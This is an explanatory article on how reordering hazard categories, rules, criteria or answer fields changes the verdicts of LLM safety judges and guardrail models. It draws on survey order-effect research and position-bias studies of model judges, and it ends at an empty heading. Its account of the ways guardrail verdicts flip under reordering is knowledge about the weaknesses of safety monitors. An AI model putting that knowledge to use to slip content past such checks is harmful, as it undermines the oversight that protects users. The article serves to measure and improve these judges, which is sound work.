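# Order effects in how language models apply hazard checklists and rubrics

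## What does order mean in a hazard checklist or rubric?

An order effect is a change in answers caused only by the sequence in which the same items are presented or answered. Survey researchers know such effects from questionnaires. The same question now arises for language models, because companies and researchers use them as safety judges. A safety judge decides whether a text or a software agent's behaviour violates a written safety policy. Many safety judges are guardrail models, usually small, which screen users' messages to another model and that model's replies. Others grade a model's answers with a rubric, a set of written scoring instructions.

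A policy or rubric has to list its hazards, rules or criteria in some order. Unless the writer gave that order a meaning, it should not affect the verdict. Few experiments have directly tested whether it does for hazard lists, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, scoring essays and labelling texts in social science.

### The parts of a safety judge's prompt

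*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented a guardrail model from Meta. Many later systems copied its prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt has four parts: a set of numbered hazard categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's, the conversation itself, and an output format. The choice between user and agent matters because one can be safe when the other is not. In the paper's example, a user safely asks how to buy a tiger in America, but the agent's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

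Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for a later version, Llama Guard 3. The prompt begins with the task, which is to check one party's messages for unsafe content under the categories that follow. It then gives the hazard taxonomy, a list of thirteen harms with codes, including S1 (Violent Crimes), S5 (Defamation), S11 (Self-Harm) and S13 (Elections). One size of the model also handles S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse). A developer can list the names alone or add a description to each. The description of Self-Harm, for example, covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating.

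The conversation comes after the list, and the output format comes last. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas. Meta's sample conversation is about the colours of apples and the sky, so it should produce only "safe". A conversation that violated the first two categories should produce "unsafe", with "S1,S2" on the next line.

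A language model reads all of this as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Thirteen hazards have to come one after another in that string, so each hazard's position is part of the input even when nobody meant the order to matter.

This format is still in use. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4 shows the same template with fourteen categories. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), a study of how added documents affect guardrail models, used the same wording for every model it tested, apart from some special tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, August 2026) describes an Nvidia guardrail model whose default list runs from S1, Violence, to S24, Economic Harm.

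Operators can also write the list themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models label content using whatever policy the operator supplies. Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, documents an example with a single rule against requests for credentials or secret keys. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a judge with a built-in taxonomy that operators can cut down, extend or replace with new rules. Meta invites developers to customize the Llama Guard categories, but its instructions include no advice on how to order them.

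### Five things that can change places

Order most obviously means the sequence of hazard categories. Moving one category usually renumbers others, because the codes follow the list. In Meta's Llama Guard 2, S5 stood for Specialized Advice. Llama Guard 3 inserted Defamation as S5 and moved Specialized Advice to S6, so the meaning of "S5" in a log depends on which model produced it. Anyone comparing results from two orders has to translate the codes into hazard names first.

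A tester who reorders a hazard checklist can keep each hazard's code, which leaves the codes out of sequence, or renumber the list, which changes both a hazard's position and its code. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail model for images, treats the order of the policy, the identifiers and the assignment of categories to slots as separate things to randomize in training, and changes the target code to match. Inan and colleagues had already shuffled category indices when they trained Llama Guard.

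**Rules and exceptions** can appear in either order within a single policy. In the prompt that Meta published for the first Llama Guard, each hazard has a "Should not" list followed by a "Can" list. Under Guns and Illegal Weapons, the bans on assisting or encouraging weapons crimes come before the permission to discuss firearm ownership. Putting the permission first wouldn't change the policy's content, but it might affect a model that gives more weight to whatever comes first or last.

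**Criteria** are the separate qualities or rules in a rubric. A grader might score a chatbot's reply for harmfulness, then accuracy, then tone. Safety judges may also have to answer several questions in one prompt. Nemotron 3.5's default prompt, for example, tells the model to decide whether the user's input is safe, whether the response is safe, whether the response is a refusal, and which categories apply. Having several questions allows carry-over, where one item, or the answer given to it, can influence the items that follow.

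**Score levels** are the described steps of a single scale. The guardrail model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses three levels of severity: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose standards apply. The report's summary lists the levels from safe to unsafe, and its definitions list them from unsafe to safe. Either order works because both keep "controversial" in the middle. Scrambling a scale makes it look odd, but scrambling a list of hazards doesn't, because hazards have no such ranking among themselves.

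**Answer fields** are part of the judge's output. Llama Guard gives the verdict, then the category codes. Nemotron 3.5 rates the user's message, then the response, then lists the categories, and it can write reasoning before all three. A language model generates its answer from left to right, so a verdict on the first line cannot draw on a list of violations the model has not yet written.

### Three outcomes that can move

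Changing the order can shift the safe/unsafe verdict, which is the outcome people usually have in mind, as well as the category cited and a numerical score. Any one of these can shift without the others.

A score is the most sensitive of these. In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so an operator can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and block text above a chosen threshold. Suppose that reordering the hazards lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.50 the text is still blocked, so the change goes unnoticed, but at 0.70 the text gets through. Ordered levels behave similarly. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe, so a shift from "unsafe" to "controversial" changes the decision only in the loose mode.

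The cited category can change while the verdict stays put, because one violation is enough to make a text unsafe. Older moderation tools make this explicit. They return a separate score for each category, and Inan and colleagues took the largest as the overall score:

overall score = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ)

The order of hazards becomes a problem when one model call has to assess several hazards listed in the same prompt. Llama Guard can avoid this by running with a single category in the prompt. Order also makes no difference when taking the largest of several numbers.

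When a text fits more than one hazard, a judge is likely to cite a different hazard if the order changes. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for training guardrail models, gives the example of a user who wants to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught. The annotations list both Guns/Illegal Weapons and Criminal Planning/Confessions. A judge that cited only the weapons category under one order and only the criminal planning category under another would still block the exchange both times.

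That difference is harmless for a service that only blocks or allows, but it matters once something downstream uses the category. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a production system usually has to tell users why it blocked a request, and they split harassment from hate partly so that they could moderate the two separately for different customers. Triton AI's sample code blocks based on one field of the answer and prints the category from another. A service might show a helpline after a self-harm code and suspend the account after a violent-crime code, so a wrong code would trigger the wrong response. Monthly counts by category can also change while the total stays the same.

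Some evaluations also count such errors. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the judge received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it chose the right label under every policy. The larger model did this on 46.3% of texts. A judge that swaps one policy's label for another's gets no credit for the text, even if it still labels the text a violation overall.

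### The invariance requirement and the flip rate

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) writes x for the text to judge and P = {p₁, …, p_K} for a policy of K rules. The judge f returns a verdict y, either safe or unsafe, and for unsafe texts also returns the set P\* of violated rules. P is a set, so its rules have no order, but a prompt has to list them in some order.

Write P′ for a version of the policy that contains the same rules in another order. The requirement on the verdict is then

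f(x, P′) = f(x, P)

for every text x and every reordering P′. For citations, the judge should name the same rules once the tester has translated the codes. For scores, the two numbers should agree to within whatever margin the application can tolerate.

Nobody can check this in full. Fourteen hazards have about 87 billion possible orders. Li and colleagues used three (the original, the reverse and a random one) and measured how consistently each text received the same verdict. The flip rate expresses the same thing from the other side. For N texts and two versions of a prompt,

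flip rate = (number of texts whose verdict differs between P and P′) ÷ N

The invented example below applies Llama Guard 3's thirteen categories to five texts, first in their usual order and then in reverse, with the codes renumbered from the top.

| Text | Usual order | Reverse order | Verdict differs | Hazard differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with a burglary | unsafe, S2 (Non-Violent Crimes) | unsafe, S12 (Non-Violent Crimes) | no | no |
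| Question about the colour of the sky | safe | safe | no | no |
| False story that a named candidate secretly moved polling day | unsafe, S5 (Defamation) | unsafe, S1 (Elections) | no | yes |
| Question about a dose of painkillers | unsafe, S6 (Specialized Advice) | safe | yes | yes |
| Joke about a nationality | safe | unsafe, S4 (Hate) | yes | yes |

Two of the five verdicts differ, so the flip rate is 2/5, or 40%. Counting changes in the cited hazard instead gives 3/5. Comparing the raw codes would wrongly give 4/5, because the burglary request's code changed from S2 to S12 even though the judge named the same hazard.

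The judge also marked three of the five texts unsafe under each order, because the painkiller question and the joke flipped in opposite directions. A dashboard with only the share of blocked texts would show 60% both times, even though the order changed how two users were treated. The flip rate compares verdicts text by text so that it counts these changes.

A flip shows that a judge's verdict changed when the order changed, but human labels are needed to tell which verdict is right. Some judges also change their answers when the identical prompt is run twice, so a flip rate means little without a baseline rate from repeated runs with no reordering.

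### When the order is part of the policy

The requirement applies only if P′ is the same policy. For example, a hospital chatbot's judge might have to apply the first rule that fits. Rule 1 permits questions about drug doses from nurses, and rule 2 forbids all questions about drugs. The judge should label a nurse's question about a morphine dose safe in this order, but unsafe if rule 2 comes first. Swapping the rules changes the policy even though their wording stays the same, so counting the different verdicts as an order effect would penalize the judge for following its instructions.

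A single word can also make a definition depend on order. In the taxonomy of Inan and colleagues, Criminal Planning comes last and covers only items that do not fit any of the harm types "above". If it were moved to the top, "above" would refer to nothing. The prompt that Meta published for the same model puts Criminal Planning third, ahead of the weapons category, but its definition omits the restriction, so the position does not change what the category covers. If the prompt had used the longer definition, a plan to buy an illegal gun would, read literally, have counted as both a weapons violation and criminal planning.

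A catch-all category can mean the same thing wherever it appears in a list. Nemotron 3.5 has Other at S14, with ten more hazards below it. In the AEGIS2.0 taxonomy, from which Singh and colleagues adapted theirs, annotators chose Other when no predefined category applied, and that condition doesn't depend on the entry's position. Before shuffling a policy, a tester should therefore look for words like "above" and "previous", rules that refer to one another by number, and statements that earlier rules take precedence. The tester has to rewrite any such passages or keep the affected rules in place.

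## How does the order of items change people's answers?

Survey researchers usually test for order effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give groups of respondents the same items in different orders and compare the answers. They may reorder the options within a single question (response order) or the questions themselves (question order). Response order is more relevant to a safety judge that picks violated categories from a list, while question order matters more for a judge that answers several questions in one prompt.

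These experiments show which features of a task make order matter to people and how large the effects can get, but they can't establish how a language model will behave.

### Choosing from a list of thirteen

The survey experiment that most resembles a hazard taxonomy asked about raising children. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing thirteen qualities of a child, the same number of entries as in Llama Guard 3's main list. People chose the three most desirable qualities and then the most desirable of all, and did the same for the least important.

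Two-thirds of the sample saw the list in the standard order, and the rest saw it reversed. After removing people with incomplete answers, Krosnick and Alwin compared 905 people who saw the standard order with 446 who saw the reversed one. The table covers six of the thirteen qualities and gives the share of people who put each one among the three most desirable.

| Quality | Place in standard order | Chosen in standard order | Place in reversed order | Chosen in reversed order |
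|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Obeys parents | 9 | 30.7% | 5 | 36.8% |
| Is considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

People tend to choose items near the start of a list more often, and this primacy effect is large for some qualities. Honesty lost 17 points when it moved from third to eleventh on the list, though it was still the most popular choice. Good manners fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity. Judgment, which moved only four places near the middle of the list, hardly changed in popularity.

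The effect almost disappeared when the same people used the same card to choose the three least important qualities. Only good manners shifted significantly. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this happened because people knew the list by then and had three fewer items to choose from. Whatever the reason, the order effect depends on what people have to do with the list as well as on the list itself.

Assignment to the two orders in the experiment was not purely random, and the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

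### Reading a list and hearing one

Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy because their respondents read the options. Someone reading down a card gives the top items more thought, because thoughts about earlier items interfere with considering later ones. The top items can also become the standard for judging the rest. People tend to look for reasons to choose an option when they think about it, so the extra thought usually helps early items.

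A reader may also stop at the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. This is called satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making.

On the telephone, the last option has the advantage instead of the first, which is called a recency effect. The same habit of looking for reasons to say yes now favors the last option because it is the freshest in memory and the interviewer usually pauses longest after it. The listener has little time to think about the first option before the interviewer starts on the second.

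Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested this with 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys, carried out between 1995 and 2000. Every question had two options with no natural order, and an average of 853 people took part in each experiment. The researchers measured the effect as

d = (% choosing an option when it came last) − (% choosing it when it came first)

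A positive d means recency and a negative d means primacy. The average d was 2.19 points. About 19% of the experiments showed significant recency, fewer than 2% showed significant primacy, and the other 79% showed no significant effect. So when people hear the questions, the effect is clearly toward recency, but it is typically small.

Recency was much stronger for some questions than for others. It was stronger when the question was hard to understand and when the options were full sentences instead of single words. It was weaker when the question sounded complete before the options arrived, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Holbrook and colleagues think this wording leads some people to form an answer before they hear any options. Recency was about 1.5 points higher for questions that began with wording like "Which of the following", perhaps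 because people knew to wait for the options.

To check this explanation, the researchers timed pauses in recordings of 71 interviews. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after an opening sentence that sounded complete, and for 0.32 seconds between options in a question that had no such break. The difference fits the explanation but was only marginally significant.

### How well does satisficing explain the results?

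Satisficing theory predicts larger order effects when a question is difficult and when the person answering has less skill or motivation. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing people with different levels of education. In the telephone experiments, the average recency effect was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had finished but not gone to college, and 0.57 among those with at least some college. Difficult wording increased the effect in the two less educated groups but made almost no difference in the college group.

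Krosnick and Alwin had found a similar pattern with the child qualities. Among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, all six qualities at the two ends of the list shifted significantly. Only one did in the more educated group, though this contrast is partly due to a difference in sample sizes.

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence, because it records what people look at. In *Eye-Tracking Data*, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008) found that people filling in a web survey looked longer at the first few options in a list than at those near the end. They were also reluctant to read definitions that were only a click away, or to look at options that the page initially hid. In *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, Höhne and Lenzner (2015) gave 84 people four questions with six-point scales that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly"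 or the reverse. They skipped some categories and looked at others unequally, but the effect on their answers was fairly small.

Order usually has a small effect on answers to rating scales. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* summarizes ten earlier studies of scales shown in ascending or descending order. In nine of them, the average answer differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations between the two orders. In the tenth, it differed by 0.66. A person who sees "agree strongly" at one end of a scale can guess the other options, but can't guess the items in a list of hazards that way. The list of thirteen child qualities is therefore a better comparison for a hazard checklist.

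Several results fit satisficing less well. Working memory declines in old age, so older people should find it harder to weigh options they have only heard. But Holbrook and colleagues found almost the same recency among people aged 65 and over (2.07 points) as among younger people (2.21). An earlier analysis of surveys from the 1970s had found a difference by age. Holbrook and colleagues suspect education was responsible, because older Americans at that time had much less schooling than younger ones.

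Tiredness as an explanation also has mixed support. The recency effect grew with the number of questions people had already answered, but this pattern was absent among the 285 experiments with twenty or fewer earlier questions. Höhne and Lenzner cite studies that found order effects even in short, simple questions, so difficulty can't be the whole cause.

Human Factors International, a usability firm, describes a web experiment by Couper and colleagues that tested whether people favour the options they see first (primacy) because they are saving effort (satisficing). Participants did favour the first options, but they did not choose "None of the above" more often in the layout that made it easiest to see, as they should have if they were saving effort. Couper and colleagues concluded that people gave the early options more thought, which can produce primacy even in someone trying to answer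 well.

Two other explanations compete with satisficing. One is that people forget some of the options. Forgetting could produce recency on the telephone, but it can't explain primacy on a printed card, where the whole list stays in view.

The other comes from *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* by Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), who wanted to explain many apparently inconsistent findings. In their account, people give an option more or less thought depending on its position and how it is presented, and more thought helps the option only if it is plausible. On a printed list, a plausible option gains from being near the top, while an implausible one does worse there because the reader has more time to think of objections. The same list could then show primacy for some options and recency for others.

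If a safety judge behaved similarly, moving a hazard to the top of the checklist would make the judge more likely to cite it for texts that fit and less likely to cite it for texts that don't. An average over all texts could hide both changes. However, Höhne and Lenzner point out that the account leaves out memory limits, the complexity of the options, and the respondent's ability and motivation, all of which seem to matter in at least some surveys.

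### When one question affects the next

The best-known experiment on question order dates from 1948. According to Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, one question asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and the other asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Hyman and Sheatsley reported in 1950 that Americans were more willing to admit Communist reporters if they had already answered the question about American ones. Schuman and Presser later replicated the experiment.

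The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it awkward to refuse the other side the same treatment. *Question Order and Fair Play* (Lorenz et al., 1995) examined this norm in a mail survey in Montana. The effect, called carry-over, depends on the person's earlier answer, so someone who had said no to the American reporters would feel no such pressure.

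In the reporter experiment, the later answer moves towards the earlier one, which survey researchers call assimilation. The opposite is contrast, where a later answer moves away from an earlier item. In the standard example, people are less likely to support abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just considered it in the case of a serious birth defect, because her reason seems weaker by comparison.

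Questions about a whole and one of its parts can produce either effect. In American survey data, people reported being happier in general when they had just been asked about their marriage. The increase occurred mostly among people who rated their marriages very happy, as assimilation would predict, because the question had just reminded them of something good. But in a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser, people reported being less happy in general when the marriage question came first.

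In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991), Schwarz, Strack and Mai found that people's answers about their marriage and their life as a whole were closely related when the marriage question came first, but much less so when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair. They explained that people try not to repeat what they have just said in conversation, so respondents who see the questions as a pair take the general one to mean "apart from your marriage". If the questions seem unrelated, a happy marriage is still on the respondent's mind and influences the general answer.

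A rubric that asks about accuracy and then about overall quality has the same structure. A human grader could let the accuracy score influence the overall score, or leave accuracy out of it because the earlier score already covers it. The rubric's author can prevent this by stating whether the overall score includes accuracy.

Question-order effects occur well beyond the United States of the 1940s. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) tested the even-handedness and abortion effects on 25,640 people in twelve countries. They specified in advance the conditions each effect should require, and both effects appeared in the countries that met those conditions. The abortion effect also appeared in some countries that did not meet them, so its explanation is incomplete. The strength of the even-handedness effect varied with national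 culture.

Schaeffer and Presser (2003) note in *The Science of Asking Questions* that question-order effects may be smaller when people see the questions on a form than when they hear an interviewer read them. A person with a form can look ahead and go back to change an answer. A language model similarly receives the whole prompt before it answers, but it normally can't revise what it has already written.

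### Ticking boxes or answering every item

If Llama Guard omits the code for self-harm, the output doesn't show whether the model evaluated that category and ruled it out or gave it little weight from the start. Survey researchers have the same difficulty with check-all-that-apply questions, where an empty box can mean "no" or that the person never read that far.

Instead of asking people to tick the items that apply, a survey can require a yes or no for every item. Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994) and Smyth and colleagues (2006) compared the two formats, and both found that people endorsed more items when they had to answer each one. Smyth and colleagues also found that people took longer to answer in the yes/no format. These results fit satisficing, since someone faced with a list of boxes can tick two or three and move on. Smyth and colleagues also checked whether yes/no questions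 merely encourage people to say yes, and found little sign of it.

The format of a checklist affects how much order matters, because a person who stops early misses the items at the bottom. Asking a yes/no question about each item should reduce this kind of primacy. It doesn't prevent earlier items from influencing later answers (carry-over), and it can create a new problem when a "yes" leads to more work.

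A survey might ask whether someone has bought a coat, shoes or a hat in the past month, with several follow-up questions for each purchase. The interviewer can ask the follow-ups right after each "yes", or ask about all the purchases first. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues compared these two orders in 2011 and found that people reported fewer purchases and other activities when the follow-ups came right away, because they soon learned that "no" made the interview shorter. The questions were the same in both versions, so this too is an order effect. A human moderator who has to fill in a form for every violation would have a similar reason to overlook the later ones.

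### People who label hate speech

Annotators who label text for hate speech or offensive language do nearly the same job as a safety judge. In 2022, Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how the order of the two categories affects the labels. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they judged it first, and in 39.3% when they judged offensive language first. Putting offensive language first did not similarly raise its share, which was 33.8% when it came first and 35.4% when it came second.

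Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, followed this with a larger experiment. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five formats. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Each of the 3,000 tweets in the full set received three sets of labels in every format.

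| Format | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

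The tick-box format produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as survey research on checklists would predict. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common format in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They could not tell why it produced fewer labels. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, while others may have exaggerated the difference between the categories because they saw them side by side.

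The hate speech button always came first, so the experiment can't show whether its position mattered. A simple preference for the first option would have made the hate speech label more common, but it was rarest in this format. Kern and colleagues later wrote that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

The other four formats do allow a comparison of orders. With two screens per tweet, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech was 1.4 percentage points lower when that category came second, a difference the researchers report as significant. The share labeled as offensive language barely changed. The gap was wider when annotators went through all their tweets for one category before starting on the other, with the share labeled as offensive language falling from 59.0% to 54.4% when that category came second. Tiredness or boredom might explain this, since people were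 seeing the same tweets again, but the researchers did not test for either.

These effects are smaller than the largest shifts in the child-qualities experiment. Annotators had only two categories to consider, both defined, rather than a list of thirteen or more to search. Most of the formats also made them answer each category separately.

Individual tweets' labels can also change without much change in the total shares. Kern and colleagues took the most common label for each tweet in each format and measured agreement between formats with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha between the two orders of the two-screen format was 0.731 for offensive language and only 0.536 for hate speech.

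That disagreement cannot all be attributed to order, because different people labelled the tweets in each format and no second group repeated a format unchanged to provide a baseline. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that even the same annotators sometimes contradicted their earlier answers when they relabelled the same items in four language tasks.

Order effects among annotators can reach a classifier through its training data. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, separately on the labels from each format. They tested the classifiers on labels from all five formats combined, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on texts with and without the label. For hate speech, the classifier scored 0.704 when its training labels came from annotators who judged hate speech first on each tweet, and 0.681 when they judged it second.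 The difference is small, and no format was best overall. Still, annotation order could affect a guardrail model trained on human labels even if the order of the model's own prompt made no difference.

The order of the texts can matter as well as the order of the categories. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that the preceding item affected an annotator's next label or score (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). The influence could go in either direction. For example, an annotator who expects "yes" and "no" to be equally common may hesitate to give the same label several times in a row. Crowdsourcing projects often show a batch to every worker in the same order, so averaging the workers' answers doesn't remove the effect. Beck and colleagues also found that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the texts (*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, 2024). Preceding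 texts can influence a safety judge that labels a batch in a single prompt, but not one that receives each text in a separate call.

Researchers still often leave item order out of their analyses. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' characteristics and the language of a text affect labels for hateful and offensive content, lists item order among the influences it did not account for.

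## Do models favour options by their position, as people do?

People tend to favour options at the top of a printed list and, more weakly, those at the end of a spoken one. Language models also change their answers when the options are reordered, but some favour the first option and others the last, and a single model's preference can reverse from one set of questions to another.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks where the model picks one option, such as choosing the better of two answers or answering a multiple-choice exam or survey question. A safety judge that picks codes from a hazard taxonomy does a similar task, but it can pick several codes or none.

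### Choosing the better of two answers

Developers often use one model to decide which of two answers is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) checked whether the same answer still won when the two were swapped. Most of the judges favoured whichever answer came first, but not all models did. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

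*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models as judges in over 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from many models with a fixed baseline answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The questions came from MT-Bench and the software-development benchmark DevBench.

Repetition stability is the share of repeats of an identical prompt in which a judge gives its most common verdict, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders, so it equals one minus the flip rate.

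Preference fairness gives the direction of the flips. If P is the number of pairs in which the judge leaned towards the first answer and R the number in which it leaned towards the second, then

raw score = R × R/(R + P) − P × P/(R + P)

The researchers rescale this raw score so that −1 means every pair flipped in favour of the first answer, +1 means every pair flipped in favour of the second, and 0 means no lean towards either. Suppose a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs, 15 times towards the second answer and 5 times towards the first. The raw score is 15 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = 10, which becomes 0.10 after rescaling.

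| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Chance can't explain most of these flips. GPT-4o almost always made the same choice when given the same MT-Bench prompt again, yet it changed its verdict on 24% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The position a model favoured was much less consistent across benchmarks. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely favoured either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude the second.

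Four of the judges also chose the best of three answers. Consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.34 for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some drop is expected because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better. The length of the prompt made little difference. For pairs, they measured the quality gap as

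gap = | win rate − ½ |

where a tie or a flip counts as half a win. Part of the result follows from this formula. A judge that flipped on every pair would give each model a win rate of exactly one half and so a gap of zero, however different the answers really were. The conclusion is plausible, but it needs support from a measure of difficulty that doesn't already contain the flips.

Newer judges flip less often, though the differences between them are large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen, the first answer therefore won either about 69% or about 31% of the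 time. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest score of 0.992, so running it again would not have exposed the problem.

The median flip rate among the 16 judges with this measurement was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use.

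Small models can be far less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Guardrail models are often similarly small, although they are trained specifically for their task.

The direction of the preference still varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries and counted the cases in which the choice depended on order. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in only one. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the same model had a fairly small lean of 0.041. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

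*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with a model as the judge, includes both a swap test and a repeat-run baseline. Identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so order accounted for most of the changes. The model favoured the second statement in the first study but had almost no lean in the other, so testers can't assume that a lean measured on one task applies to a new one.

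### The letter or the place

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured answers from "Assistant 1". In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 might favour either the answer it reads first or the label "1". The same ambiguity affects exam questions, which always list option A first, and hazard taxonomies, which start with S1.

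Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions. Moving every correct answer to position A raised the score of one early model, LLaMA-30B, from 53.1% to 68.2%. Moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the correct answer was at C (74.2%) and worst when it was at D (60.9%).

To separate the two explanations, the researchers calculated the share of questions a model got right when the correct answer was A, then B, C and D. They used the standard deviation of the four shares to measure bias. A model without a preference would score close to zero, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5 on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

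They then shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C down the page. Each letter now appeared in every position, so a preference for the first position would no longer favour any one letter. The bias hardly changed, at 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the bias fell to 1.0. On a second set of questions, the bias was 3.3 with ordinary letters, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 with none.

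Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the bias was a preference for certain option letters. Position also mattered for some models, but irregularly. Removing the letters left little bias in LLaMA-13B but a lot in LLaMA-30B. In two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly, perhaps because the letter and position preferences had been offsetting each other.

Removing the letters in the second test also changes how the model answers, since it can no longer reply with a single letter. *ABCD* (2026) found that the way a model gives its answer introduces a bias separate from those caused by labels and positions. Some of the improvement that Zheng and colleagues saw may therefore have come from having the model write out an option in full.

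Labels don't always increase position bias, either. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. The models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. The task is different, but the result suggests that an unlabelled list can still have position bias.

Llama Guard answers with codes such as S1 and S11, so it could favour certain codes as well as certain positions. These experiments did not include hazard codes, but the first test would be easy to adapt. A tester can move each hazard while keeping its code, then repeat the test with the codes renumbered. If the verdicts change only in the second version, the codes are the likelier cause.

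### Exam questions and current models

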